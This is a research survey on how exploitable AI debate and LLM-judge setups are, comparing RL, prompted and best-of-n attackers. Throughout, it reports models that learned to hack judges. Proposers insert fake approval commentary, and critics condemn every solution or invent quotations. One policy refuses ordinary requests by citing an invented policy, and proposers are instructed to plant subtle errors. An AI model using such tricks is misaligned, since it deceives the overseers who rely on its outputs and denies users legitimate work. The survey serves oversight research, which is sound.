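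The win rate in self-play gives no information about NashConv, because the two players' win rates always sum to 1. If the current proposer wins 53% of verdicts and the current critic wins 47%, the lower bound on NashConv is 0.53 + 0.47 − 1 = 0, however exploitable the players are. A steady win rate also doesn't show that learning has finished, since both players may be improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched nearby checkpoints against each other, and found that neither role improved consistently after about 40% of training. But a fresh attacker could still find a weakness that neither player had discovered, as happened with KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence.

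Self-play is more informative about the judge, because the judge stays frozen while the debaters learn. If the judge makes more errors on the same kind of problem late in training, changes in the debaters' texts must be the cause. The error rate they reach is a lower bound on the highest rate that any pair of debaters could cause.

The share of correct solutions also changes as the proposer improves, which complicates the comparison. A judge that accepts everything looks more accurate when more solutions are right. Kenton and colleagues track the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four combinations of verdict and truth and is less sensitive to this shift. It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. They treat a fall in the coefficient during training as the sign of reward hacking.

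Self-play also mixes two pressures on the judge, since one debater gains from errors that the other is rewarded for exposing. Training a proposer alone against a frozen judge applies only the first pressure, and it is the closest thing in the debate literature to a full RL attack.

### A proposer alone against the judge

Kenton and colleagues started from a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems, split evenly between training and validation, resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

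In the runs without a critic, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. It had learned to add fake commentary from the judge or an opposing debater to its solutions, as if someone had already checked and approved the work. About 90% of its outputs included such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unproved shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

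Two attempts to make the judge harder to fool backfired. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer learned to hack it faster. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and led to more severe hacking later.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and largely stayed there. A proposer trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The difference in peak accuracy with and without a critic is only two percentage points, and it comes from three runs without a critic and four with one, three of which differed in the critic's word limit. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics treat several answers to the same question as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. The decline after the peak in the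 runs without a critic is stronger evidence about the judge, because it occurred under sustained training and the judge's correlation with the truth also fell.

Every model that Kenton and colleagues trained alone on an LLM judge's rewards learned to hack the judge. They hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find flaws in it, however intelligent the source, unless something in the training prevents this. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together are also a fixed source of reward, so if the hypothesis is right, a proposer trained against them should eventually learn to win without being correct, even if self-play against a changing critic had kept it honest. The experiments on mathematics don't test this prediction directly.

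### What critics learn

Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in the runs without word limits, where the critic won almost every debate. They attribute the critic's advantage to the order of play, since the critic can read the solution and adapt its attack, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any critique. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words kept the game balanced enough for the proposer to keep learning.

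Under these limits, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped and to complain about ambiguities in the problem's wording. The complaints sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic began to bluff. It invented quotations from the solution and accused the proposer of misreading the question, which easily swayed the judge. Letting the proposer reply slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy.

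In the Qwen project, the critic behaved worse. The debaters argued over the harder questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In one version, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic replied. A four-turn version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final reply from the critic. In the four-turn version, agreement between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge began rejecting correct solutions.

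The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language, whether or not it contained an error. In the four-turn game, it often agreed with the proposer in its first critique, then condemned the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. The same pattern emerged more slowly with a stronger judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B itself.

Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. With the weak judge, the proposer ended up more accurate than one trained without a critic and less accurate than one trained on correct answers. Even when the judge rejected most solutions, both better and worse, the better ones could still win slightly more often, and comparing solutions within a group requires only such differences. These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more effort into the debate prompts than into the proposer-only prompts.

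The two projects reached different conclusions about whether debate training protects the judge. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions correctly before training, so the critic had little room for honest improvement. Their own problems were harder. Length could also explain some of the difference. The Qwen critics could write up to 768 tokens (roughly 550 words), more than three times the longest limit that Kenton and colleagues tested. Nobody has varied length and difficulty separately in the same setup.

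The Qwen result also complicates measuring a frozen proposer. A critic trained against it might win with the same denunciations that work on any solution. The critic's high score would be a valid lower bound on what a best response achieves, but it would reflect the judge's susceptibility to harsh language much more than the quality of this proposer's mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to help the judge. They collected solutions from a frozen copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether by defending the solution or attacking it. The critic improved slowly at this, but when they rewarded it only for classifying the solutions correctly itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. The difficulty therefore lay in changing the judge's verdict, not in telling good solutions from bad ones. They suggest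 that the judge may have responded too little to the critic's arguments, or that its votes may have been too noisy to learn from, but they leave the question open.

### A small model that fooled larger judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how far an attack found by RL can transfer beyond the judge used in training. They studied which judges give useful rewards on open-ended tasks such as writing, which have no answer key. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight reasoning model, as the reference and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained other models to score well with the small judges.

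Some judges gave a score without reasoning first, and policies trained against them behaved much like the lone proposer in the mathematics experiments. Most of these policies eventually earned the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. Policies trained against some of the reasoning judges scored well with both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b.

Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge, got its high scores by refusing ordinary requests. It cited an invented policy that forbade exactly what the user had asked for, signalled that its response was over, and then added a favourable assessment of the refusal. Liu and colleagues found this strategy throughout the 100 outputs they inspected. They had already put warnings against manipulative outputs in the judge's prompt, and further changes aimed at this pattern failed to stop it.

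The same policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in its training. On the creative-writing questions of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared two responses, scored 86% on them.

Liu and colleagues' attacker was far smaller than the models it fooled. This suggests that a language attacker may not need to match its target's general ability, at least when a general trick works and the task does not require a correct answer. Similarly, *Beyond Reasoning* treats a small network as enough to exploit a fixed opponent in Liar's Poker.

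Whether the attack carried over depended on how the small judge was trained. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses (100 is perfect) and the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies after training.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with marking guides from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low |
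| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned by RL only | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the lowest agreement in the table produced a successful attack on gpt-oss-120b, while the judge with the highest agreement did not. Agreement on ordinary responses is therefore a poor predictor of whether a small model can substitute for a large target. Imitating the target's reasoning also seems to have reproduced some of its weaknesses.

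None of these policies trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores, so none is a full RL best response to it. Training on those scores directly might find an even stronger attack. Even the indirect attack took about 120 hours for a 1,200-step run, with 32 GPUs training the policy and another 32 running the judge.

### The missing test against a frozen debater

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a full RL run against a frozen LLM debater that had gone through debate training. Several experiments come close, but each differs from this setup in an essential way.

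Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer against frozen critics accessed through an API. They report, without giving figures, that this worked no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. The critics were meant to improve the proposer, so the experiment was not designed to measure how much a best response could gain against them. In the experiment with frozen solutions described above, the critic was rewarded for correct verdicts, not for beating the proposer.

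Piche and colleagues used RL to train agents against frozen opponents, but in a negotiation game rather than debate. Players negotiate over how to divide items, and a greedy player can take advantage of a generous one. Agents trained with standard RL learned to exploit a frozen gpt-oss-120b, set to low reasoning effort, because it was too cooperative. Piche and colleagues also trained an agent to cooperate while punishing greed, froze it, and trained an opponent against it with standard RL. This opponent did not learn to exploit the frozen agent and moved towards cooperation.

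The failure against the second agent with a single training method is weak evidence of robustness. Both players can also gain at once in these negotiations, so an opponent's high payoff need not come at the target's expense, as it always does in a debate with a constant-sum reward.

Testing a debater the same way would require little extra setup. An experimenter could take the final checkpoint of a self-play run, freeze it in the critic's role, and continue training a separate copy as the proposer. Freezing the opponent would also remove some complications of self-play. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and they note that progress in one role may interfere with the other because the two share weights.

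### Why a full run is still only a lower bound

A full RL run can miss even an obvious weakness. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained models to play prover-estimator debate. In this variant, a prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then tries to pick the subclaim with the least accurate probability, and the process repeats until an outside model checks a simple claim. In theory, the prover can exploit a badly calibrated estimator.

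Guan and Hou used Llama-3.2-1B as both prover and estimator, on questions about long passages. They updated the estimator at every iteration to make its probabilities more accurate, and updated the prover by RL every fifth iteration. The estimator remained poor, with around 60% accuracy. In a sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, it gave probabilities close to one half at every level. Yet the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative with the 1-billion-parameter model and near zero with the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models.

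This low score is weak evidence about the estimator because the prover barely changed from its starting model. The KL divergence between the two stayed almost flat, and Guan and Hou expect that a frozen prover would have done about as well. The score is therefore close to one measured without an attacker.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Their experiment is too small to support such a general conclusion. In 100 iterations the prover received at most 20 updates, with three debates per question and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many of the prover's subclaims also had little to do with the original claim, which made the reward noisier. One next step they propose is to calibrate the estimator, then run an experiment with it frozen.

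Larger runs can also fail when reward is sparse. With 512 debates per step, as in the Qwen project, an attacker writes 51,200 texts in 100 steps. If its starting model produces a winning trick once in 10,000 texts, the trick will appear about five times. If the rate is one in a million, the chance that it appears at all is about 5%. Smaller successes during training can raise these odds by making the model more likely to produce the trick.

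Averaging several votes gives partial credit, which makes success less sparse. It can also lead training to a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves even though a very different one would do better. This may have happened to the critic models in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, whose complaints about ambiguous wording won occasional votes but few debates. The separate classification experiment showed that a model of the same kind could recognise wrong solutions, so better critiques were perhaps possible.

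Even frequent rewards can be too noisy to learn from quickly. When a text has an even chance of winning each vote, the average of eight independent votes has a standard error of about 0.18. At that noise level, distinguishing a strategy that wins 55% of votes from one that wins 50% takes about 100 debates with each strategy, ignoring variation between problems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds a related problem in a mathematical model of learning through debate, where noise in the verifier's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately. However, that result concerns learning correct answers, while an attacker can exploit the judge's consistent errors and is hindered only by the random ones.

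The starting model and the length of the run also affect the result. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, scores from the gpt-oss-120b judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly, apparently because the policies had found a strategy that worked. Stopping after 600 steps would have made the judge look much more robust than it was. Policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B never matched the Llama policy on Arena-Hard, even with the same training method.

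Training runs also differ by chance, so a single run can miss the strongest attack. If one run in three finds it, three independent runs will all miss it about 30% of the time. The best score from several runs gives the tightest bound, provided that the experimenter retests the winning attacker on fresh debates. Published debate experiments rarely include enough repeated runs to estimate how much attackers vary. For example, the four debate runs of Kenton and colleagues differed in word limits and prompts, so they cannot isolate the effect of the random seed.

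A prompt or a search could beat a full reinforcement learning run against a debater, even with less compute. In poker, local best response with one hand-written rule won over three times as much from Slumbot as a large trained attacker did.

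## Prompted attackers and saved checkpoints

An experimenter can get a new attacker without training one, either by giving a model a different prompt or by loading a checkpoint from an earlier training run. Most of the compute then goes to playing enough debates to measure the attacker's score.

### What a prompt can tell the attacker

The simplest prompted attacker follows a fixed instruction, such as "Persuade the judge that this solution is wrong." It gets no feedback from the target, so its score depends on how well the instruction's writer guessed what would work.

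A prompt can also describe the judge. In their standard prompt, Kenton and colleagues tell the proposer that the judge may be less capable than it is and will rely entirely on its explanation. An attacker's prompt could also include the judge's own instructions. One instruction is to reject any solution that cites an advanced theorem without proving it, so a proposer that knows this can leave such theorems out. The prompt could also include tricks from earlier training runs. The proposer that trained alone against the judge had to learn to add fake commentary, but an attacker can request it with one sentence in the prompt.

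Telling the attacker about the judge doesn't break the rules of the game, because a best response is tailored to its target. It would break the rules only to give the attacker information about the current debate that it isn't allowed to see.

More elaborate attackers use feedback from their past games. Some read the transcripts and results before they play again, and others have an automatic optimiser rewrite their prompt after each batch of attempts. Both kinds need many games against the target before the final test.

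### Deceiving the judge and winning the debate

Kenton and colleagues tested whether training would override an instruction to deceive. They told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. They advised it to solve the problem correctly in its private reasoning, plant one subtle error, such as a wrong sign, and keep everything else rigorous.

At first the proposer did this badly. It made unexplained leaps and gave answers that its own working did not support. Sometimes it revealed that it was supposed to give a wrong answer.

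RL then trained the proposer out of following the instruction, and it went back to solving problems correctly, with about the same peak accuracy as under the standard prompt. The reward penalised only lost votes, not dishonesty, so the change suggests that following the instruction made the proposer lose votes. Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that solving the problem was the easier way to win. In the run with a weakened judge and no critic, the proposer took about 20% of training to unlearn the instruction and then began to hack the judge.

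A made-up example shows why an instruction to deceive can produce a poor attacker. Suppose an ordinary proposer solves 70% of problems, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 40% of its wrong ones. The proposer wins

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.75

of the votes. A deceptive proposer is always wrong. Even if its careful disguises raise the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions to 60%, it wins only 0.60. That gives an empty bound, because the ordinary proposer has already shown that a best response wins at least 0.75. A proposer with instructions to win would answer correctly when it could and disguise its errors when it couldn't, which would earn 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.81.

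The deceptive proposer is still useful for measuring a verifier's error rate. It raised the share of wrong solutions the verifier accepted from 40% to 60%, and 60% is a tighter lower bound on the worst case.

Kenton and colleagues also wrote a deceptive prompt that tells the critic to attack correct solutions and defend wrong ones. A critic earns votes only when the judge rejects the solution, so a critic that follows this prompt faithfully gives up debates it could have won by attacking wrong solutions. In the example, the ordinary critic wins the remaining 0.25. Suppose the deceptive critic gets the judge to reject 20% of correct solutions, up from 10%, but only 30% of wrong ones, down from 60%. It wins 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.23, slightly less than the ordinary critic, while the judge's error rate rises from 19% to 35%.

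In the experiment, the untrained deceptive critic was vague, often missed blatant errors and sometimes conceded to plainly flawed mathematics. When it was trained against a weakened judge, it invented errors throughout training, and the judge accepted them.

### Adversarial peers made by a prompt

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested a fixed instruction in a debate without a judge. Three models answered a question independently, then read one another's answers and revised their own over several rounds. The researchers made one model adversarial by altering the right answer into a plausible wrong one and telling the model to commit to it, argue for it briefly and skip any checking. Because the wrong answer was made from the right one, the adversary had information that an ordinary debater lacks.

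On hard MATH problems, a panel of three Llama-3.1-70B models finished with 42% accuracy. When an adversarial gpt-oss-120b replaced one of them, the honest members' accuracy fell to 22%. When the replacement was an honest gpt-oss-120b, their accuracy was 71%.

The study's main measure, the share of revisions that end in a wrong answer, barely changed under attack, from 89% in the all-Llama panel to 90% with the adversary. But the Llama models changed their answers at 12% of opportunities among themselves, while the honest models did so at 44% with the adversary present. Harmful revisions therefore rose from 11% of all opportunities to about 40%.

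The same kind of prompt had uneven effects when the adversary was another copy of the same model as the honest members. Nilayam and colleagues took the questions that every honest member first answered correctly and counted how often at least one of them ended up wrong. When an adversary replaced one of the three honest members, this rate rose from 13.6% to 30.8% for Llama-3.1-70B. For GPT-4.1, it rose only from 8.7% to 9.1% on MATH, but from 0.4% to 7.3% on SciBench, a set of science problems. A test on MATH alone would have made GPT-4.1 look almost immune. Yet on MATH the adversary caused errors in some debates and stopped honest copies from abandoning right answers in others. The comparison understates the harm because the panel with an adversary has only two honest members who could go wrong, while the all-honest panel has three.

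Replacing one of the two remaining honest Llama models with an honest gpt-oss-120b cut the Llama panel's rate to 6.1%. Part of that drop may reflect gpt-oss-120b's own ability, since the rate now includes its answers.

### When an untrained critic changes the verdict

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied debates in which the models were prompted but not trained to debate. A proposer answers a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzle. A critic then agrees or disagrees and argues for its view, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic.

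The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of cases it judged correctly.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
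| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the effect of general capability.

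Elasky and colleagues' post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a case of each kind. In one, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The program checked only whether s was less than n, although the sum can never be below 2n − 1. A judge without a critic accepted the program. When the critic gave the correct limit and a failing example, the judge worked through both and rejected it. In the other case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when n was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, mistakenly treated the program as having a special case and accepted it.

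The critic in these debates was free to agree, so the gains measure how much it helped the judge, not how many debates it could win. But the results suggest that an untrained critic will often be a weak attacker. Its valid objections may fail because the judge doesn't check them, and it seldom raises invalid ones, since most of the critics' errors were approvals of wrong answers. Early in training, the critic of Kenton and colleagues also often conceded. Its default prompt told it to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but training produced the same fault-finding critic whether it used this prompt or one that asked for the strongest case against the solution.

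In the three pairings where debate helped, removing the rebuttals left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Rebuttals may matter more with trained critics, since the critic in the four-turn Qwen debates learned to save its condemnation for the last turn.

The wording of the judge's prompt mattered more. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge's performance without a critic improved. Rewording the judge's prompt between tests therefore changes the game, even if the judge's weights stay the same.

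### Learning from past games

The method in *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns from past games without changing any weights. In each round, a model plays with eight candidate prompts against a frozen target, which is the same model with its default prompt. The model then reads a sample of the games and writes lessons from them. It adds new lessons to a shared memory, merges similar ones and deletes any that contradict each other. The method keeps the prompts with the best results, after penalizing those whose strength is still uncertain, and writes replacements for the rest. Most candidates also get some of the lessons in their context. Five rounds with 50 games per prompt take 2,000 games.

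Xie and colleagues then tested the best prompts in five two-player games against three other models. Qwen2.5-7B won 20.9% of games on average with its default prompt and 44.3% with MEMO. Self-play RL reached 45.0% but used 38,000 games. MEMO did better than RL in two negotiation games and a small poker game. RL was well ahead in the board game SimpleTak (47.3% to 34.0%) and the card game Briscola (53.3% to 31.1%).

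The memory accounted for most of MEMO's gain. With GPT-4o-mini in three of the games, selecting prompts by their results raised the average win rate from 23.8% to 27.1%, and adding the memory raised it to 48.1%.

These win rates, measured against models that played no part in selecting the prompts, show that the lessons transfer to new opponents. But testing exploitability requires the win rate against the frozen model itself, which could be higher.

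### Automatic prompt optimisation

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an optimiser that uses a language model to revise prompts. GEPA runs a prompt on a few training questions, then gives the model the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. The model proposes a new prompt to correct what went wrong. If the new prompt scores better on those questions, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that have the best score on at least one question, favouring those that lead on many. This keeps strategies that would be lost if GEPA always revised the prompt with the best average score.

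GEPA suits attacks on a judge that explains its verdicts. RL learns only from the share of votes, but GEPA could also use the judge's written evaluation, which may indicate why an attack failed.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with the RL algorithm GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3-8B. The model's average score was 45.2 before optimization, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 with GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. GEPA scored higher on every task except AIME-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, where GEPA scored 32% and GRPO scored 38%.

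The RL runs were short for debate training. The Qwen project used 512 debates per step, so 24,000 attempts would last 47 steps there, and the worst effects on its judge came after step 50. GRPO also gained only one point on one task and lost a point on another, so longer or better-tuned runs might have done much more. The comparison shows that GEPA learns faster from few attempts, but not that RL would end up with a lower score.

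The AIME result matters for attacks on a critic because the problems used by Kenton and colleagues resemble AIME problems. If a proposer needs better mathematics to win, RL may help it more than a new prompt would. A prompt optimiser looks better suited to finding a trick that the model can already perform.

Agrawal and colleagues found such a trick when they reversed the objective and used GEPA to search for an instruction that made GPT-5 Mini fail. The instruction could not contradict the task or leave out anything the model needed. GEPA developed the instruction on older AIME problems, and it reduced accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. It added irrelevant trivia to the usual directions, and the model then ended most responses with the literal placeholder for the answer. The attack exploited a formatting rule and revealed little about the model's mathematical ability. GEPA was also editing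 the target's own instructions, which a debater cannot do.

Later tests of GEPA by other researchers have had mixed results. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%, partly through formatting rules that turned near misses into exact matches. This gain came from a single optimisation run and might differ in another. In Xie and colleagues' games, GEPA raised Qwen2.5-7B's average win rate only from 20.9% to 28.8%, far below RL's.

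*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tests Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe. GEPA improved the model's rating, but the model still played well below a reference player called one_step. Its play also became much more repetitive, and the number of distinct games out of 200 fell from 96 to 6. A repetitive attacker tests few of the target's possible weaknesses, although repetition isn't harmful in itself, because some deterministic strategy is always a best response to a frozen opponent.

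An optimised prompt can also overfit to its training questions. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded a software agent's prompt from 5 lines to 103. Much of the new prompt consisted of lessons about particular training tasks, and it hurt performance on new tasks. An attacker's prompt therefore needs a final test on questions that weren't used to optimise it.

Optimisation may add little to a good hand-written prompt for a critic. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA improved a cooperative reviewer's results by 1.5 and 2.8 points on two measures. In Arcadia Alignment's debates, a prompted critic did about as well as an optimised one.

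### Saved checkpoints as attackers

A training run usually saves many checkpoints, and each can be used as an opponent for any other. If one model plays both roles, each checkpoint can serve as either proposer or critic.

Kenton and colleagues used such matches, called cross-play, to see when their debaters stopped improving. They played each checkpoint against itself and against opponents saved 5% of training earlier and 5% later. The table shows made-up proposer win rates for matches of this kind.

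| | Proposer at 45% | Proposer at 50% | Proposer at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic at 45% | 0.54 | 0.57 | not played |
| Critic at 50% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Critic at 55% | not played | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The diagonal gives the self-play results, which hardly change. The proposer's win rate rises from left to right in each row, so later proposers do better against the same critic, and it falls from top to bottom in each column, so later critics do better against the same proposer. Both players are improving at about the same pace, so the self-play win rate doesn't show their progress.

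The table also gives a lower bound on NashConv for the checkpoint at 50%. The best proposer in its row wins 0.56, and the best critic in its column holds the proposer to 0.51, so NashConv is at least 0.56 − 0.51 = 0.05.

In the actual experiment, the critics stopped improving consistently down the columns at about 25% of training, and the proposers stopped improving along the rows at about 40%.

If every entry in the table were 0.53, the bound would be zero, which would mean only that no neighbouring checkpoint does better than the current opponent. Those checkpoints are closely related to the target and were trained to beat the opponents of their own time, so they are likely to share its blind spots. Matches between checkpoints can't reveal a winning trick that none of them has discovered. In KataGo's arms race, for example, the final version beat its old attackers nearly every time but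 lost most games to a new one at a moderate search setting.

Steady improvement against neighbouring checkpoints can also mislead. If both players cycled through rock, paper and scissors during training, each new checkpoint would beat the one before it without the players getting better overall. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling, but a slow cycle might barely show between opponents only 5% of training apart. Playing every checkpoint against every other would be a better test. With 21 checkpoints, that takes 441 pairings instead of 61. At 100 debates per pairing, that is 44,100 debates, about as many as in 86 training steps of the Qwen project.

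Small samples can also make equal win rates look different. With 100 debates per entry, each win rate has a standard error of about five points. Even if all the true win rates were equal, the highest of the three entries in a row would be about four points too high on average, and the lowest in a column about four points too low. The difference would suggest a NashConv of about 0.08 when the true value over these checkpoints is zero. Replaying the best pairings on fresh questions removes this bias.

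## Best-of-n sampling as an attacker

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from an unchanged model and prompt and keeps the one that scores highest. To attack a frozen critic, an experimenter draws n solutions to a problem, lets the critic reply to each, has the judge score the debates and submits the solution that scored highest. To attack a frozen proposer, the experimenter draws n critiques of its solution and keeps the one that gets the most votes. The attack changes no weights, so it also works on models that are available only through an API.

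Best-of-n sampling is an allowed strategy if the attacker may test texts on copies of the target and the judge before committing to one. It needs those copies for every new question, while a trained attacker needs them only during training.

### How selection shifts the odds

Suppose a pool holds N outputs, ranked by score from 1 (lowest) to N (highest), and the attacker draws n of them with replacement. All n draws have rank r or lower with probability (r/N)^n. The best draw has rank exactly r if every draw is at or below r and at least one reaches it, so the chance of selecting that output is

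(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

For example, if four solutions win 20, 40, 60 and 80% of verdicts, an attacker with n = 2 selects them with probabilities 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, which raises its average win rate from 50% to 62.5%. In a pool of 50 with n = 10, the attacker selects the top solution 18% of the time and one of the top five 65% of the time.

One pool therefore gives an estimate for every n without new sampling. But the same output can be drawn more than once. Twenty draws from a pool of 50 contain fewer than 17 different outputs on average, so the formula slightly understates what 20 fresh outputs would achieve.

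*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for sampling directly from a model. The probability that a random output scores no higher than the given output replaces r/N, and the probability that it scores strictly lower replaces (r − 1)/N.

Researchers often describe the strength of an attack by its KL divergence from the starting model. If no two outputs tie and each is individually unlikely, best-of-n has a KL divergence of almost exactly

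ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, we can replace each output's score with its percentile u, which is uniform between 0 and 1 for an ordinary draw. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), so selection multiplies the probability of an output at percentile u by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over selected outputs, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

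The table shows how slowly this distance grows and how likely n draws are to include a strategy the model uses once in 10,000 outputs. That chance is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

| n | KL formula (nats) | Chance that the rare strategy appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.8% |

Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely. A trick that would win every debate but appears once in 10,000 solutions therefore adds almost nothing to the score of a best-of-10 attacker.

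Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n picks the bad one with probability 1/2^n, and its KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

A similar limit applies when a judge gives only wins and losses. If half of all solutions win and the attacker breaks ties at random, selection can at most double the probability of each winning solution. Drawing 1,000 solutions then achieves hardly more than drawing ten. If a fifth of solutions get all eight votes from a judge, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats, for any n. Quoting 5.91 nats for such an attack would greatly overstate the divergence.

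### How luck can invalidate the bound

The attacker's score is a valid lower bound only if the attacker would get the same score in new debates. Suppose the judge gives one verdict on each of ten critiques, and each critique would win half of all verdicts. The probability that at least one wins is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. If the experimenter selects a winning critique and reports that same verdict, the attacker appears to win almost every debate, although its true win rate is 50%. If no critic can do better than 50%, the reported win rate is far above that of the best response.

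Collecting more votes reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With eight votes on each of the ten critiques, the selected critique would still win about 76% of its votes on average.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high score is real. If true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected true advantage is the apparent advantage multiplied by

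variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise).

Suppose the critiques' true win rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 0.01). Eight votes add noise with a variance of about 0.03, so only a quarter of the apparent advantage is real. A critique that won seven of its eight votes, 37.5 points above average, would win about 59% of new votes on average.

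The remedy is to select the text with one set of verdicts and score it with a fresh set. Noise in the first set weakens the attacker, because the attacker sometimes picks a mediocre text that received favorable verdicts by chance. The score on the fresh set is still an unbiased estimate of how well that attacker does.

The opponent's replies are also partly random. Suppose ten solutions each contain a flaw that the frozen critic finds half the time. The attacker plays one debate with each and keeps a solution whose flaw the critic missed. Counting that debate as the result would in effect let the attacker choose its opening move after seeing the reply, which the rules forbid. The chosen solution would still win only half the time against new critiques.

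An attacker that follows the rules can average each solution's score over several simulated critiques, commit to a solution and then face a fresh critique. The rules let it read that critique before choosing its rebuttal.

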